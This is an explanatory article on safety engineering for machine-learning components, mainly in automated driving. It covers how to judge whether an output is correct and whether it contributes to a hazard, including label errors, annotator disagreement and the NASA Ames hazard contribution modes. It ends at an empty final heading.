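# Classifying how machine-learning outputs contribute to system hazards

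## Why a correct output is not always a safe one

Cars, robots, medical devices and industrial plant use machine-learning (ML) components, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Their outputs include a box around a pedestrian, an estimate of distance and a steering angle. An output is correct if it agrees with a reference value, such as a human label or a measurement. It contributes to a hazard if it helps to put the surrounding system into a dangerous state. The two judgements often differ. A detector can miss a car that has no bearing on safety, and a machine can act on an accurate reading and still hurt someone. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, notes that robots can injure people or damage equipment even when their motions execute correctly. Safety engineers have several schemes for classifying outputs by both correctness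 and contribution to hazards. They developed most of these schemes for automated driving, so most of the examples come from cars.

### From sensor to brake

A conventional automated car handles information in stages. Sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) produce raw measurements. Perception software turns these into a list of objects with positions and sizes. Prediction estimates where each object will go next, planning picks a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into actuation (steering, braking and accelerating).

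Perception is the stage that depends most heavily on learned models. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the boundary between sensor data and the structured picture of the world that every later stage uses. If an obstacle is missing from that picture, the planner cannot reliably avoid it unless it drives so cautiously that performance suffers everywhere.

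In some newer, end-to-end designs, one model maps sensor data directly to a planned path or a steering command. Many of these models still produce intermediate detections and maps that an analyst can inspect. Those that don't leave the analyst much less to classify. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) argued in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that a fully end-to-end system has no separate components in the usual sense, because any internal division of tasks emerges during training and can change arbitrarily when engineers retrain the model.

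### Hazard, harm, requirement and operating conditions

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. By this definition, a car doing exactly what its designers intended cannot present a hazard. Salay and colleagues objected that when a driver overrates an automated steering function and stops watching the road, the danger grows although nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448, a companion standard, drops the reference to malfunction. Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that it ties hazards to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, whatever the cause.

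Outside the car industry, the definition is wider still. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. A chemical plant that releases toxic gas while the wind is blowing away from the town is in a hazardous state, even though nobody gets hurt. The practical reason for this definition is that engineers can control the release but not the wind.

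For most purposes, a hazard is a system state or behaviour that can lead to harm under some conditions. It belongs to the whole system, never to one part. Brake failure, for example, can cause the hazard of a vehicle not keeping a safe distance from obstacles. Similarly, missing a pedestrian is an event inside the perception software, and it contributes to a hazard only if the car ends up on a course toward the pedestrian with too little room to stop.

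A requirement is a stated or assumed demand on what a component or system must do, and a failure is an output or behaviour that does not meet one. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* illustrates how strictly engineers use the word "failure". If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody required them to stop a car in that distance.

Requirements hold under assumed conditions. For an automated vehicle, those conditions make up its operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a system meant only for freeways in daytime and good weather. Such a system might use satellite positioning to check the road and a camera to check for daylight and fog. If the camera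 check relies on an ML component, it will sometimes be wrong about whether the car is inside its ODD. A human pilot who stays on the ground in a storm makes this check by judgment. Koopman and Widen point out that a driverless vehicle has to enforce its own limits and respond safely when conditions push it outside them without warning.

### Fault, error, failure

The classical account of how computer systems go wrong is a chain from fault to error to failure. Its standard form comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

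Suppose a programmer gets a unit conversion wrong in the code for a rarely used radar mode. The fault lies dormant until the radar switches to that mode. Then it becomes active and puts a wrong distance into memory, which is an error. If the wrong distance reaches the component's output, the component has failed, and its failure acts as an external fault on the planner, which can then have its own error and failure. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never become failures. The program may overwrite the wrong distance before anything uses it, or a second sensor may supply a better value.

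In machine learning, "error" usually means the difference between a component's output and its reference value. Calling this difference "output error" helps avoid confusion with other meanings of "error".

The chain suits ordinary software because someone has written down what the software should do. ISO 26262 likewise assumes that engineers specify a component's behaviour completely, then verify each refinement against the specification. Salay and colleagues ask what the specification would be for recognising a pedestrian. People understand such categories partly from examples, and rules capture only some of what they understand. An engineer can rule out some false detections by requiring that a pedestrian be less than nine feet tall, but no list of such rules fully defines a pedestrian, so better documentation will not supply the missing specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in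 Automotive Software* (2018) adds that this difficulty is what drew engineers to machine learning for perception.

The National Academies report treats data as the specification of a machine-learning model's correct functioning. It concludes that this specification will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and lidar scan. For inputs that fall between the collected examples, safety depends on the assumption that the model interpolates sensibly.

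When a trained detector misses a cyclist, the original fault can be hard to find. The code may have run as written, and the training may have worked normally. Every training set is incomplete, so calling this one faulty for that reason would make every training set faulty.

Salay and colleagues argued that however unusual ML faults are, they always result in an incorrect output for some input. Most software fails this way, so they concluded that existing failure analysis applies. That seems right, but it presupposes that someone can say which outputs are incorrect, and human labellers do not always agree. It also leaves out correct outputs that contribute to a hazard. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system meets a specification that did not adequately describe its function. Their older scheme can therefore account for a missing requirement in principle, though in practice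 engineers tend to discover the missing requirement after the accident.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, keeps the shape of the chain and replaces the links. Limits in the training data or the model's architecture leave the model with an insufficiency (ISO 21448 has a broader term, functional insufficiency). Certain inputs expose it, and the model produces an erroneous output. A safety-related failure follows only if later processing does not compensate enough to prevent an unsafe action. In place of a full specification Burton uses a contract:

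for every input *i*: if *A*(*i*) holds, then *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) must hold.

Here *A* is a set of assumptions about the operating conditions, *M*(*i*) is the output of the ML system, and *G* is a set of guarantees that the output has to satisfy. The guarantees can be looser than "always match the reference value". For example, a contract for "detect a pedestrian in the road" would specify what characterises a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much cover the system must detect one, and how many misclassifications in a row are tolerable. Under such a contract, missing a pedestrian in a single frame is an output error but not necessarily a failure.

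### Two directions of analysis, and a table

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is the usual bottom-up method. The analyst lists a system's parts, identifies how each can fail, and traces each failure forward to its effects. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare classify it as a forward search. In top-down hazard analysis, the analyst starts with a hazardous state, such as "vehicle does not maintain safe distance from obstacles", and looks for anything that could cause it. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, is top-down and includes control actions that are unsafe even though no part has failed. Fault trees are also top-down, but Leveson considers them inadequate for safety when their branches contain only component failures. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) similarly criticizes applying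 FMEA to AI, because the method targets component defects and is meant to be embedded in a wider analysis of system behaviour.

A component-by-component search can overlook hazards like the one that destroyed the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs and software both met their requirements. When the legs deployed, their sensors produced spurious signals, which engineers knew to be normal. The software treated these signals as touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut off the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface.

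Leveson calls this kind of case "reliable but unsafe". The reverse, "safe but unreliable", describes a device that breaks down often but always into a harmless state. In lecture slides, Thomas (2016) drew "unreliable" and "unsafe" as overlapping regions and filled in the methods that address each part. Thomas put FMEA in the part that is unreliable but not unsafe, fault trees and related methods in the overlap, and three question marks in the part that is unsafe but not unreliable.

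Replacing "reliable" with "correct" gives a table for ML outputs.

| | Safe result | Hazardous result |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct output** | A classifier labels a traffic light green. The junction is clear and the car drives through. | A classifier labels a traffic light green. The car enters the junction and collides with a fire truck crossing on red with its siren on. |
| **Wrong output** | A detector misses a parked car 50 m away in the next lane. The car drives past it. | A tracker follows the front half of an articulated bus and ignores the back half. The car hits the back half. |

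Both entries on the right come from robotaxi crashes that Koopman and Widen describe. Both cells in the top row have the output "green" and differ only in what else was at the junction.

The fire truck crash also shows that the classification depends on which output one examines. Traffic rules required the robotaxi to yield, so something else in the car was at fault, perhaps another output or a gap in the planner's rules. In the bus crash, the software correctly detected the back half of the bus, but the tracking stage then wrongly discarded it. The table sorts one output at a time, so a single accident can fill several cells. A later scheme from NASA Ames, the hazard contribution modes, further divides the hazardous column by whether the output was expected.

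### What a test set leaves out

Developers normally judge an ML component on a test set, a stored collection of inputs with their reference values. Comparing outputs with reference values sorts the outputs into the two rows of the table, but not into its columns, because the result of an output also depends on how fast the car was going, what the planner did and who else was on the road. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) classifies benchmark scores as properties of a component, necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety.

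A little arithmetic makes the dependence visible. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it. For a stationary obstacle in the car's path their equations reduce to

*a* = *v*² / (2(*R* − *vt*)),

where *v* is the car's speed, *R* the distance to the obstacle and *t* the reaction delay, which they set at 0.3 seconds. Take an obstacle that the detector still misses at 30 metres. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h) the car needs to brake at about 1.9 m/s², which falls in their "safe" band. At 20 metres per second it needs about 8.3 m/s², close to the 10 m/s² they take as the physical limit. On a test set both misses count the same.

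Kaul and colleagues applied their measures to three detection and tracking systems on two public collections of recorded driving, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Between 65 and 93 per cent of the errors fell below the study's thresholds for criticality. Ranking systems by their number of errors could also put them in the wrong order. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT reported fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but its phantoms lasted longer and would have prompted about one and a half times as much needless braking in total. These figures are rough because the collision check ignores lanes, and about 90 per cent of the missed cars that it rated critical on nuScenes were not in the vehicle's path. This flaw exaggerates the danger, so the true share of harmless errors is if anything larger. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find cases to examine more closely, but advise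 against using them to certify safety.

Liao and colleagues study the same problem using simulated crashes. They show two predicted boxes for a truck ahead that are equally wrong by the standard measures of overlap and position, but only one is likely to cause a collision, because it places the near side of the truck farther away than it is. Across detection models, the standard accuracy score, mean average precision, had a correlation of 0.699 with the collision rate in simulation, which leaves about half the variation unexplained. A score that also measures whether the predicted box covers the side of the object facing the car had a correlation of 0.925. Liao and colleagues designed this second score themselves, and a correlation across models is little evidence about any single output. Still, the gap between the two correlations is large and consistent with the braking results.

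More data of the same kind also cannot fix errors caused by information missing from the input. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) studies models that decide whether to allow typed commands to industrial controllers. Its audit looks for pairs of identical inputs that require opposite answers because the plant is in a different state. A model that sees only the input must get one of the two wrong. The two green lights in the table are such a pair. The remedy is to add the plant's state to the input, then swap the states and check that the answers change with them.

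Burton's measured failure rate only approximates the failure rate in operation. It is the share of test inputs, among those meeting the assumptions, on which the system breaks its guarantees. The calculation weights every input equally, but some inputs are more common than others on real roads, and nobody knows the true frequencies across a complex ODD. Salay and colleagues warn that safety-critical cases are often rare among possible inputs, so even a representative data set may contain few of them.

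## What counts as a correct output

ISO 26262 defines an error as a discrepancy from the "true, specified or theoretically correct" value. For ML components, these three values can differ, and which one can serve as the reference depends on the task.

| Task | Usual reference value | Example of an output error |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A human label or a measurement | The detector reports an empty road where a labeller drew a box around a pedestrian. |
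| Prediction | The distribution of possible futures | The predictor rules out a turn that the other car could plausibly make. |
| Planning | A desired policy, often an expert's driving | The planned path passes much closer to a cyclist than the expert's did. |
| Reinforcement learning | The action that earns the most reward | The component picks an action that earns less. |

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) points out that prediction and planning have no ground truth. A recording shows only one of the possible futures. A predictor that rules out a plausible turn by another car is therefore wrong even if the car goes straight.

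In reinforcement learning, a component learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020), which introduced the NASA Ames scheme, uses the optimum of the reward function as the reference where no ground truth exists. In its example, an unmanned aircraft has learned that banking left is a good way to avoid collisions. Another aircraft then appears head-on at short range, where the rules of the air require both to bank right. Banking left still maximises the reward, so it is correct by this reference, even though it may be catastrophic. One could also call the turn an error because the designers wrote the wrong reward function and it fails by the one they intended. Both descriptions are accurate, so the analyst has to state which reward function is the reference.

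Perception looks simpler, because the pedestrian is either there or not. But a test set contains only somebody's estimate of what was there.

### Mistaken labels

The best-known survey of label errors is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021). They used trained models to flag suspicious labels in ten popular data sets of images, text and audio, then showed each flagged example to five crowd workers. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. By this standard, at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15 per cent in a set of handwritten digits to about 10 per cent in a set of doodles.

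In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, 2,916 of the 50,000 validation images were counted as label errors. For 1,428 of these, a majority of the workers who reviewed them agreed on a better label. For another 597, most workers thought both the original label and the suggested alternative applied, and for 293 they thought neither did. There was no majority for the remaining 598. So for about half of these errors, the workers did not agree on a single correct label to replace the original.

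In object detection data sets, the usual labelling mistake is to leave out an object. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated four well-known data sets in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. Crowd workers marked every possible object, others drew boxes, and at least 11 people judged the class of each box. In KITTI, a street-scene data set, the number of labelled objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348. Missing boxes outnumbered wrong classes by more than twenty to one in all four data sets.

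Most of the objects missing from KITTI's labels were small or doubtful. The count drops from 22,710 to 961 when limited to objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class had at least 80 per cent support. The count also includes objects in areas that KITTI's creators had marked "don't care", where an unlabelled pedestrian may reflect a convention rather than a mistake.

The new labels greatly changed detectors' scores. On KITTI, the average precision of one detector, RT-DETR-L, fell from 78.5 to 27.3. That of Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because some of its apparent false detections were real objects. Grounding DINO therefore overtook RT-DETR-L, although Penquitt and colleagues describe model rankings as largely stable. Expert reviewers estimated that the new labels still miss 4 to 12 per cent of visible objects, depending on the data set.

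Measurements also contain errors. A rotating lidar takes about 100 milliseconds to sweep a scene, and a car at 30 m/s travels 3 metres in that time. Annotators fit a box to the laser points but give every box in the sweep the same timestamp, so a box may show where a car was slightly before or after that time. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) estimated the true motion in ten sequences from each of three driving data sets and found boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place, mostly along the direction of travel. The Argoverse 2 sequences were the fastest-moving in that data set, so typical errors there are probably smaller.

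They also tested how much such errors matter by adding random errors of similar size to the Argoverse 2 validation labels. The average precision of a leading detector fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a bigger drop than its 2.3-point lead over the previous best. A detector that exactly reproduced a misplaced box would be scored as correct even though it put the object in the wrong place.

### Competent annotators who disagree

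More careful labelling can correct mistakes, but it cannot resolve every disagreement. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes annotation uncertainty, which comes from unreliable labelling, from inherent uncertainty, which comes from a lack of information in the input. Better training and more annotators reduce annotation uncertainty, but they cannot supply details missing from a photograph.

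Stutz and colleagues' case study uses photographs of 419 skin conditions. For one photograph, a dermatologist gave melanoma as the only diagnosis. Two others put hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, first and melanoma lower down, and another listed neither. The usual procedure merges such rankings into a single label. Stutz and colleagues instead generated many label distributions compatible with the rankings and counted how often the top condition changed. The top condition was significantly uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. A classifier's accuracy could differ by up to 4 percentage points depending on which distribution served as the reference.

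The results depend on how much one trusts the annotators, which is an adjustable setting in the method. Labels for everyday objects are much more certain. When about 50 people labelled each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, only 178 of 10,000 test images fell below 99 per cent certainty.

In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) gave six dermatologists, each with over 20 years' experience, 190 images of skin lesions that five neural networks had consistently misclassified and 80 that all five had classified correctly. They measured agreement by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The dermatologists' agreement with the data set's labels was 0.61 on the correctly classified images and 0.08 on the misclassified ones. Their agreement with one another also fell, from 0.456 to 0.275.

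Cino and colleagues conclude that the images are ambiguous, partly because some are blurred. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since choosing images on which every network contradicts the label tends to pick out mislabeled ones.

Doctors usually settle doubts about a skin tumour by examining tissue under a microscope, but this reference diagnosis also varies between pathologists. According to *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), a panel of pathologists agreed completely on 424 of 792 cases, and on only 10 of 73 non-invasive melanomas.

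Disagreement limits the score that even an expert can reach. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, treat each expert's answer as the toss of a biased coin. If a share *p* of experts chooses the majority label, another expert from the same population should match it with probability *p*, so

expected accuracy = *p*.

One study tested this on 500 chest X-rays by scoring three radiologists against the majority vote of five others. Their average accuracy was 0.95 where the five were unanimous and 0.63 where the five had split three to two, close to the predicted 0.6. Judged by majority vote, a competent radiologist is therefore "wrong" on more than a third of the closest cases. Those cases can also make a weak model look expert. At spotting medical devices such as tubes, the radiologists far outscored the models on unanimous cases, but the models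 scored slightly higher on the three-to-two splits.

### Is a person pushing a bicycle a pedestrian?

Annotators can also disagree about what a word covers, even when they see everything in a picture clearly. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, discuss the border between "pedestrian" and "rider". Labelling guides commonly count someone pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, but someone sitting on one at a red light is a less clear case. A widespread rule counts anyone with at least one foot on the ground as a pedestrian, but annotators can't apply it when a parked car hides the person's feet. Schwirten and colleagues argue that no finite set of rules covers every case, and that a longer guide causes more mistakes because annotators can't remember it all. The distinction can matter on the road. In the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, an automated test car's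 software kept changing its classification of a woman pushing a bicycle.

Schwirten and colleagues measure the ambiguity of a yes-or-no question from annotators' votes:

*α* = 1 − 2*γ* |*p* − ½|,

where *γ* is the share of annotators who give a definite answer and *p* is the share of those who answer "yes". Unanimity gives 0 and an even split gives 1, as does a panel in which nobody can tell.

They then removed objects with an ambiguity of 0.65 or more from a pedestrian detector's training data. The data set had no votes, so they used a model's estimates of them. The detector raised fewer false alarms but missed slightly more people. It did worse on heavily hidden people, who are hard to label, because many of them had been removed.

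Removing ambiguous objects from the test set improved every score. *nuReasoning* (2026), a driving data set, also drops cases that stay ambiguous after expert review. This keeps the reference values clean, but a car still has to avoid the people whom annotators found hard to label.

### Six votes to four

Suppose a model outputs "rider" for a person who has a bicycle and whose feet are out of sight. Of ten annotators, six choose "pedestrian" and four choose "rider". The ambiguity is 1 − 2 × |0.6 − 0.5| = 0.8, which is above the 0.65 cut-off.

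By majority vote the output is wrong and scores 0. Scored by the share of annotators who agree with it, it gets 0.4, against 0.6 for "pedestrian". For models that output probabilities, Penquitt and colleagues use a similarity measure that extends this idea:

similarity = 1 − ½ Σ |*m* − *h*|,

where *m* is the model's probability for a class, *h* is the share of annotators who chose it, and the sum runs over all classes.

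| Model's output | Majority vote | Label distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian 100% | 1 | 0.60 |
| Rider 100% | 0 | 0.40 |
| Rider 55%, pedestrian 45% | 0 | 0.85 |

The model in the last row gives the minority label the higher probability, but it still scores better than a model that gives all its probability to the majority label, because its probabilities are closer to the annotators' split. The majority label can also change from one panel to another. If 60 per cent of all competent annotators would say "pedestrian", a new panel of ten would have a majority for "rider" about one time in six and would tie one time in five.

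The table of correct and hazardous outputs requires a yes or a no, so a label distribution needs a cut-off. For example, an output could count as correct if at least 30 per cent of annotators chose it. Suppose the planner uses cycling speed for a person labelled as a rider, calculates that they will soon be out of the lane, and keeps the car going. The person is actually walking and is still in the lane when the car arrives.

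Under majority vote, this is a wrong output with a hazardous result, and the obvious repair is to retrain the detector. The 30 per cent rule makes the output correct, but the result is still hazardous, so attention shifts to the planner, which relies on a distinction that people cannot draw reliably. If the planner had slowed down for either label, the same change of rule would have moved the output from "wrong, safe" to "correct, safe". The scoring rule affects only whether the output counts as correct, not whether its result is safe. The 30 per cent cut-off is also arbitrary, and a cut-off of 50 per cent would make the output wrong again.

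### Defining correctness by what the system needs

The car in this example needed only the information that somebody, whether a pedestrian or a rider, was in the lane and might stay there. One could therefore call an output correct if it gives the rest of the system the information it needs, whatever the label. Under this definition, the vote on the bicycle would be irrelevant, and errors that make no difference to the car would no longer count.

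Evidence from planning supports the proposal. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared planned paths with an expert's driving in 151 difficult scenes. Over five seconds, paths from a planner called Poutine averaged 2.44 metres from the expert's, and those from another planner, RAP, averaged 2.62 metres. Annotators then judged whether each path added a threat absent from the expert's path. Poutine's paths were closer to the expert's but added a threat in 65 per cent of scenes, compared with 51 per cent for RAP's. This can happen because a small deviation toward another car can be dangerous, while a large one may be a different safe route. About half of the 65 per cent comes from a category for poor driving quality, so that figure should be discounted somewhat. Threats in the collision category appeared in 17 per cent of scenes.

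Judging by need does not remove disagreement, however. The labels that three of the project's researchers gave for Poutine overlapped by 79 per cent, and annotators from outside the project were less consistent. *CoLT-Drive* (2026), a driving benchmark, uses a set of acceptable actions as its reference. Its three reviewers agreed least about hazards in the road, where staying in lane cautiously and steering around the hazard could both be reasonable. Coarser categories help only in part. When Stutz and colleagues grouped their 419 skin conditions into low, medium and high risk, which is closer to what a patient needs to know, certainty rose on average but many cases remained very uncertain.

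Defining an output as correct whenever it gives the system what it needs to stay safe also makes the classification circular, because an analyst would have to know whether an output was hazardous before deciding whether it was correct. "Correct" would just mean "safe", so the table's cells for correct but hazardous outputs and for wrong but safe outputs would always be empty.

The robotaxi that met a fire truck at a green light needed to stop. If engineers judged the classifier's output by what the car needed, they would conclude after the crash that "green" was wrong, and they might retrain a classifier that was working correctly. Smith and colleagues avoid this by measuring accuracy against the reference value and setting the safety threshold separately, so an output can be accurate and still unsafe.

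The objection rules out judging each output by its consequences. It is weaker if engineers work out what the system needs beforehand and write this down as requirements, as in Burton's contracts. A requirement might be to report every person in the lane within 60 metres, as a pedestrian or a rider, with a position accurate to half a metre. Both labels for the person with the bicycle would meet it, and an analyst could check this without knowing what the car did next. If an output met the requirement and the car still hit someone, the output would be correct but would have contributed to a hazard, and there would be reason to doubt the requirement itself.

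Defining a correct output without reference to safety works better for perception than for planning. An engineer can describe where a person is without mentioning safety, but any desired policy for driving already includes not hitting people. In *CoLT-Drive*, reviewers start from the acceptable actions for a scene, remove the surrounding vehicles from the image, and add any actions that have become safe. The acceptable actions there are roughly the safe ones, so a planner's output can be correct and still hazardous mainly when the reviewers or whoever wrote the policy overlooked something.

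## The four hazard contribution modes

Smith and colleagues, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and NASA's Ames Research Center, wanted a bottom-up analysis for ML components that, unlike FMEA, would also cover correct outputs. Their hazard contribution modes classify outputs by accuracy, by whether they can put the surrounding system into a hazardous state, and by whether anyone expected them. They hypothesize that the scheme applies to any kind of learning and any kind of system, including software-only systems, and support this with four examples from driving and aviation.

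### Accurate, acceptable and failed outputs

The scheme sets two limits on output error. An output is accurate if its error is within the smaller limit, the bound on accuracy. The larger limit comes from the component's requirement, and an output whose error exceeds it has failed. An output with an error between the two limits is inaccurate but operationally acceptable, such as a rough distance that the planner can still use. These terms describe a single output, unlike a classifier's accuracy on a test set, which is a frequency over many inputs.

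Safety depends on a separate threshold. Engineers set it for the whole system, for example as a set of states that the vehicle must not leave, and then work out what it implies for the component's output. Smith and colleagues do not specify how to work this out, and for simplicity they treat the system's threshold and the component's as equivalent. An output that crosses the threshold can lead to a hazardous state, but does not always do so.

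A lane-keeping function that estimates the distance from the car to the edge of its lane is an example of how the limits interact. The numbers are invented. The error is the estimated distance minus the true distance, so a positive error means the car has less room than the estimate indicates. An estimate is accurate if it is within 0.10 m of the true distance and meets the requirement if it is within 0.30 m. It is unsafe if it overestimates the distance by more than 0.08 m.

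| Error | Accuracy and requirement | Safety | Hazard contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 m | Accurate | Safe | None |
| +0.09 m | Accurate | Unsafe | Accurate and hazardous |
| −0.20 m | Not accurate, acceptable | Safe | None |
| +0.20 m | Not accurate, acceptable | Unsafe | Hazardous with error |
| +0.35 m | Failed | Unsafe | Hazardous with error |
| −0.35 m | Failed | Safe | None |

The estimate that is 0.09 m too long is unsafe, while the one that is 0.20 m too short is safe, although it is less accurate. No single limit on the size of the error can give this result. Suppose an output with error *e* were unsafe whenever

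|*e*| > *s*.

For +0.09 m to be unsafe, *s* would have to be less than 0.09, but for −0.20 m to be safe, it would have to be at least 0.20. No number meets both conditions. Under any limit of this form, every output less accurate than an unsafe one is also unsafe.

Smith and colleagues' diagram includes an accurate output that is unsafe and a less accurate one that is safe. They describe the diagram as intentionally simplified and suggest that real thresholds may need to be regions or more complicated surfaces. The simplest addition to a threshold is the direction of the error. The car's position also matters, since an overestimate of 0.20 m may do no harm when the car is in the middle of a wide lane.

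The table's requirement is also flawed, because it allows an overestimate of 0.20 m, which is unsafe. Engineers could forbid any overestimate above 0.08 m, but an error of +0.09 m would then be both accurate and failed. The scheme doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that every accurate estimate meets the requirement. If the engineers also tighten the bound on accuracy to match, no accurate estimate is unsafe. Better requirements can therefore fix the problem of small errors that cross a strict safety threshold. Smith and colleagues' examples of accurate but hazardous outputs are harder to deal with, because they involve little or no error when measured against the chosen reference.

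### Expected and unexpected performance

Smith and colleagues call performance expected if the component does at least as well in operation as it did during validation and calibration, for the inputs that the system requirements cover. Unexpected performance is an output, behaviour or system-level effect that nobody anticipated and that did not appear during validation. Either kind can be accurate or have an error. Merging "not accurate" and "failed" into "with error" leaves four hazardous combinations, which are the four modes.

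An example of the Expected and Accurate mode is a lane-keeping function on a road where roadworks have changed the lane markings. The training data contained no temporary or removed markings. The component finds a line and measures the distance to it correctly, but it is the old line, so the car may drift into the next lane. Smith and colleagues propose that this mode arises when safety analysts have identified a condition that can lead to a hazard, such as unusual surroundings or a sensor malfunction, but the developers leave it out of the training and test data, include too little of it, or fail to reflect it in the quantity that training optimises.

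Expected with Error covers the same function on a road with normal markings. Small errors come from the sensor, from where it sits on the car, and from the processing and merging of its data. If the developers ignored their combined effect on safety, the component may place the lane edge farther away than it is, as in the +0.20 m row of the table. A steering command meant to keep the car in its lane then takes it out. Smith and colleagues list several causes:

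- unbalanced training data, which represent the safety threshold poorly
- an optimisation objective that takes too little account of the threshold
- validation that omits conditions in which the threshold matters

Adversarial changes to the input, which an attacker designs to mislead the model, can also push a safe output over the threshold.

Smith and colleagues illustrate the Unexpected and Accurate mode with the unmanned aircraft that banks left in a head-on encounter. They suggest that this could happen in airspace without air traffic control, where light aircraft with human pilots also fly. The causes overlap with those of the Expected and Accurate mode, but Smith and colleagues add dataset shift (a difference between training data and operational data) and insufficient validation. Here, validation may have missed some collision geometries, aircraft types or speeds.

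An example of the last mode, Unexpected with Error, is a pedestrian detector that does well on average in validation but at night misses a person in dark clothing against a dark background, so the car does not brake. Smith and colleagues attribute the miss to covariate shift, a form of dataset shift in which the distribution of inputs differs between training and operation. Dataset shift also includes prior shift, in which the distribution of outputs changes, and concept shift, in which the joint distribution of inputs and outputs changes.

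### How the modes differ from failure modes

A hazard contribution mode always involves danger but need not involve a failure, while a failure mode may involve no danger. In the lane-edge table, the error of −0.35 m is a failure that contributes to no hazard. The errors of +0.09 m and +0.20 m contribute to a hazard without being failures, and the error of +0.35 m is a failure that also contributes to a hazard. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend using their modes to supplement FMEA. The modes are also more abstract than failure modes, so one can cover many specific failures.

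Burton's causal chain, by comparison, begins with an erroneous output, so a correctly measured distance to an old line would not start it.

The scheme also separates modes from causes. A few weeks before the 2020 paper appeared, members of a system-safety mailing list were discussing Microsoft's online list of machine-learning failure modes. Pai (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, remarked that many entries were failure modes of components, while others were part of the development process and so potential causes. In the 2020 scheme, poor sampling and dataset shift appear only as causes. The separation matters because one cause can lead to several modes. For example, poor sampling could produce either a wrong distance to the lane edge or a correct distance to the wrong line.

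### Arguing that a mode is under control

A safety argument is a structured set of claims that connects a statement about safety to evidence an auditor can check. Smith and colleagues use Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format in which each claim branches into the claims and evidence that support it. They give one reusable pattern in full, for the Expected and Accurate mode. Its top claim is that the developers have acceptably managed this mode for a particular component and hazardous state.

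One of the two arguments for the claim covers the component's outputs. For each output, the developers must show either that it is not hazardous when accurate or that the system masks it (suppresses or replaces the value) when it exceeds the safety threshold. The pattern explicitly assumes that the system can detect when an output exceeds the threshold.

In the other line, the developers give evidence that they have mitigated each general cause of the mode. They would include known precursors of hazards in the training and validation data, add a penalty for them to the loss function (the quantity that training minimises), and test the model thoroughly on them. For the modes with error, Smith and colleagues propose deriving the component's safety thresholds from the system's, then using them in the data, the loss function and the tests. They caution that some of these measures have their own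 problems. For example, adding more varied data can prevent the training algorithm from settling on a solution.

The old lane marking example shows that the pattern depends heavily on the assumption about detection. The distance to the old line is within the usual range, so a range check would accept it. The car would need another source of information, such as a map or the path of the vehicle ahead.

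Checking outputs one by one is also difficult when the same output can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. "Green" was the right answer both at the clear junction and at the one with the fire truck. The developers would have to consider each output together with each situation, and the hard part is listing all the situations. Reasoning about causes can partly make up for an incomplete list, but only for causes that somebody has thought of.

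Developers repeat the pattern for each hazard, and each of the other three modes has its own pattern. A component that could contribute to five hazards in all four ways would need 20 such arguments. A further pattern combines the results into a claim about the component's whole contribution, on the assumption that managing each mode separately is enough. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this provides only part of the assurance, because a component's contribution often depends on other components and how they interact. They leave that analysis out of scope.

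### Detecting what nobody expected

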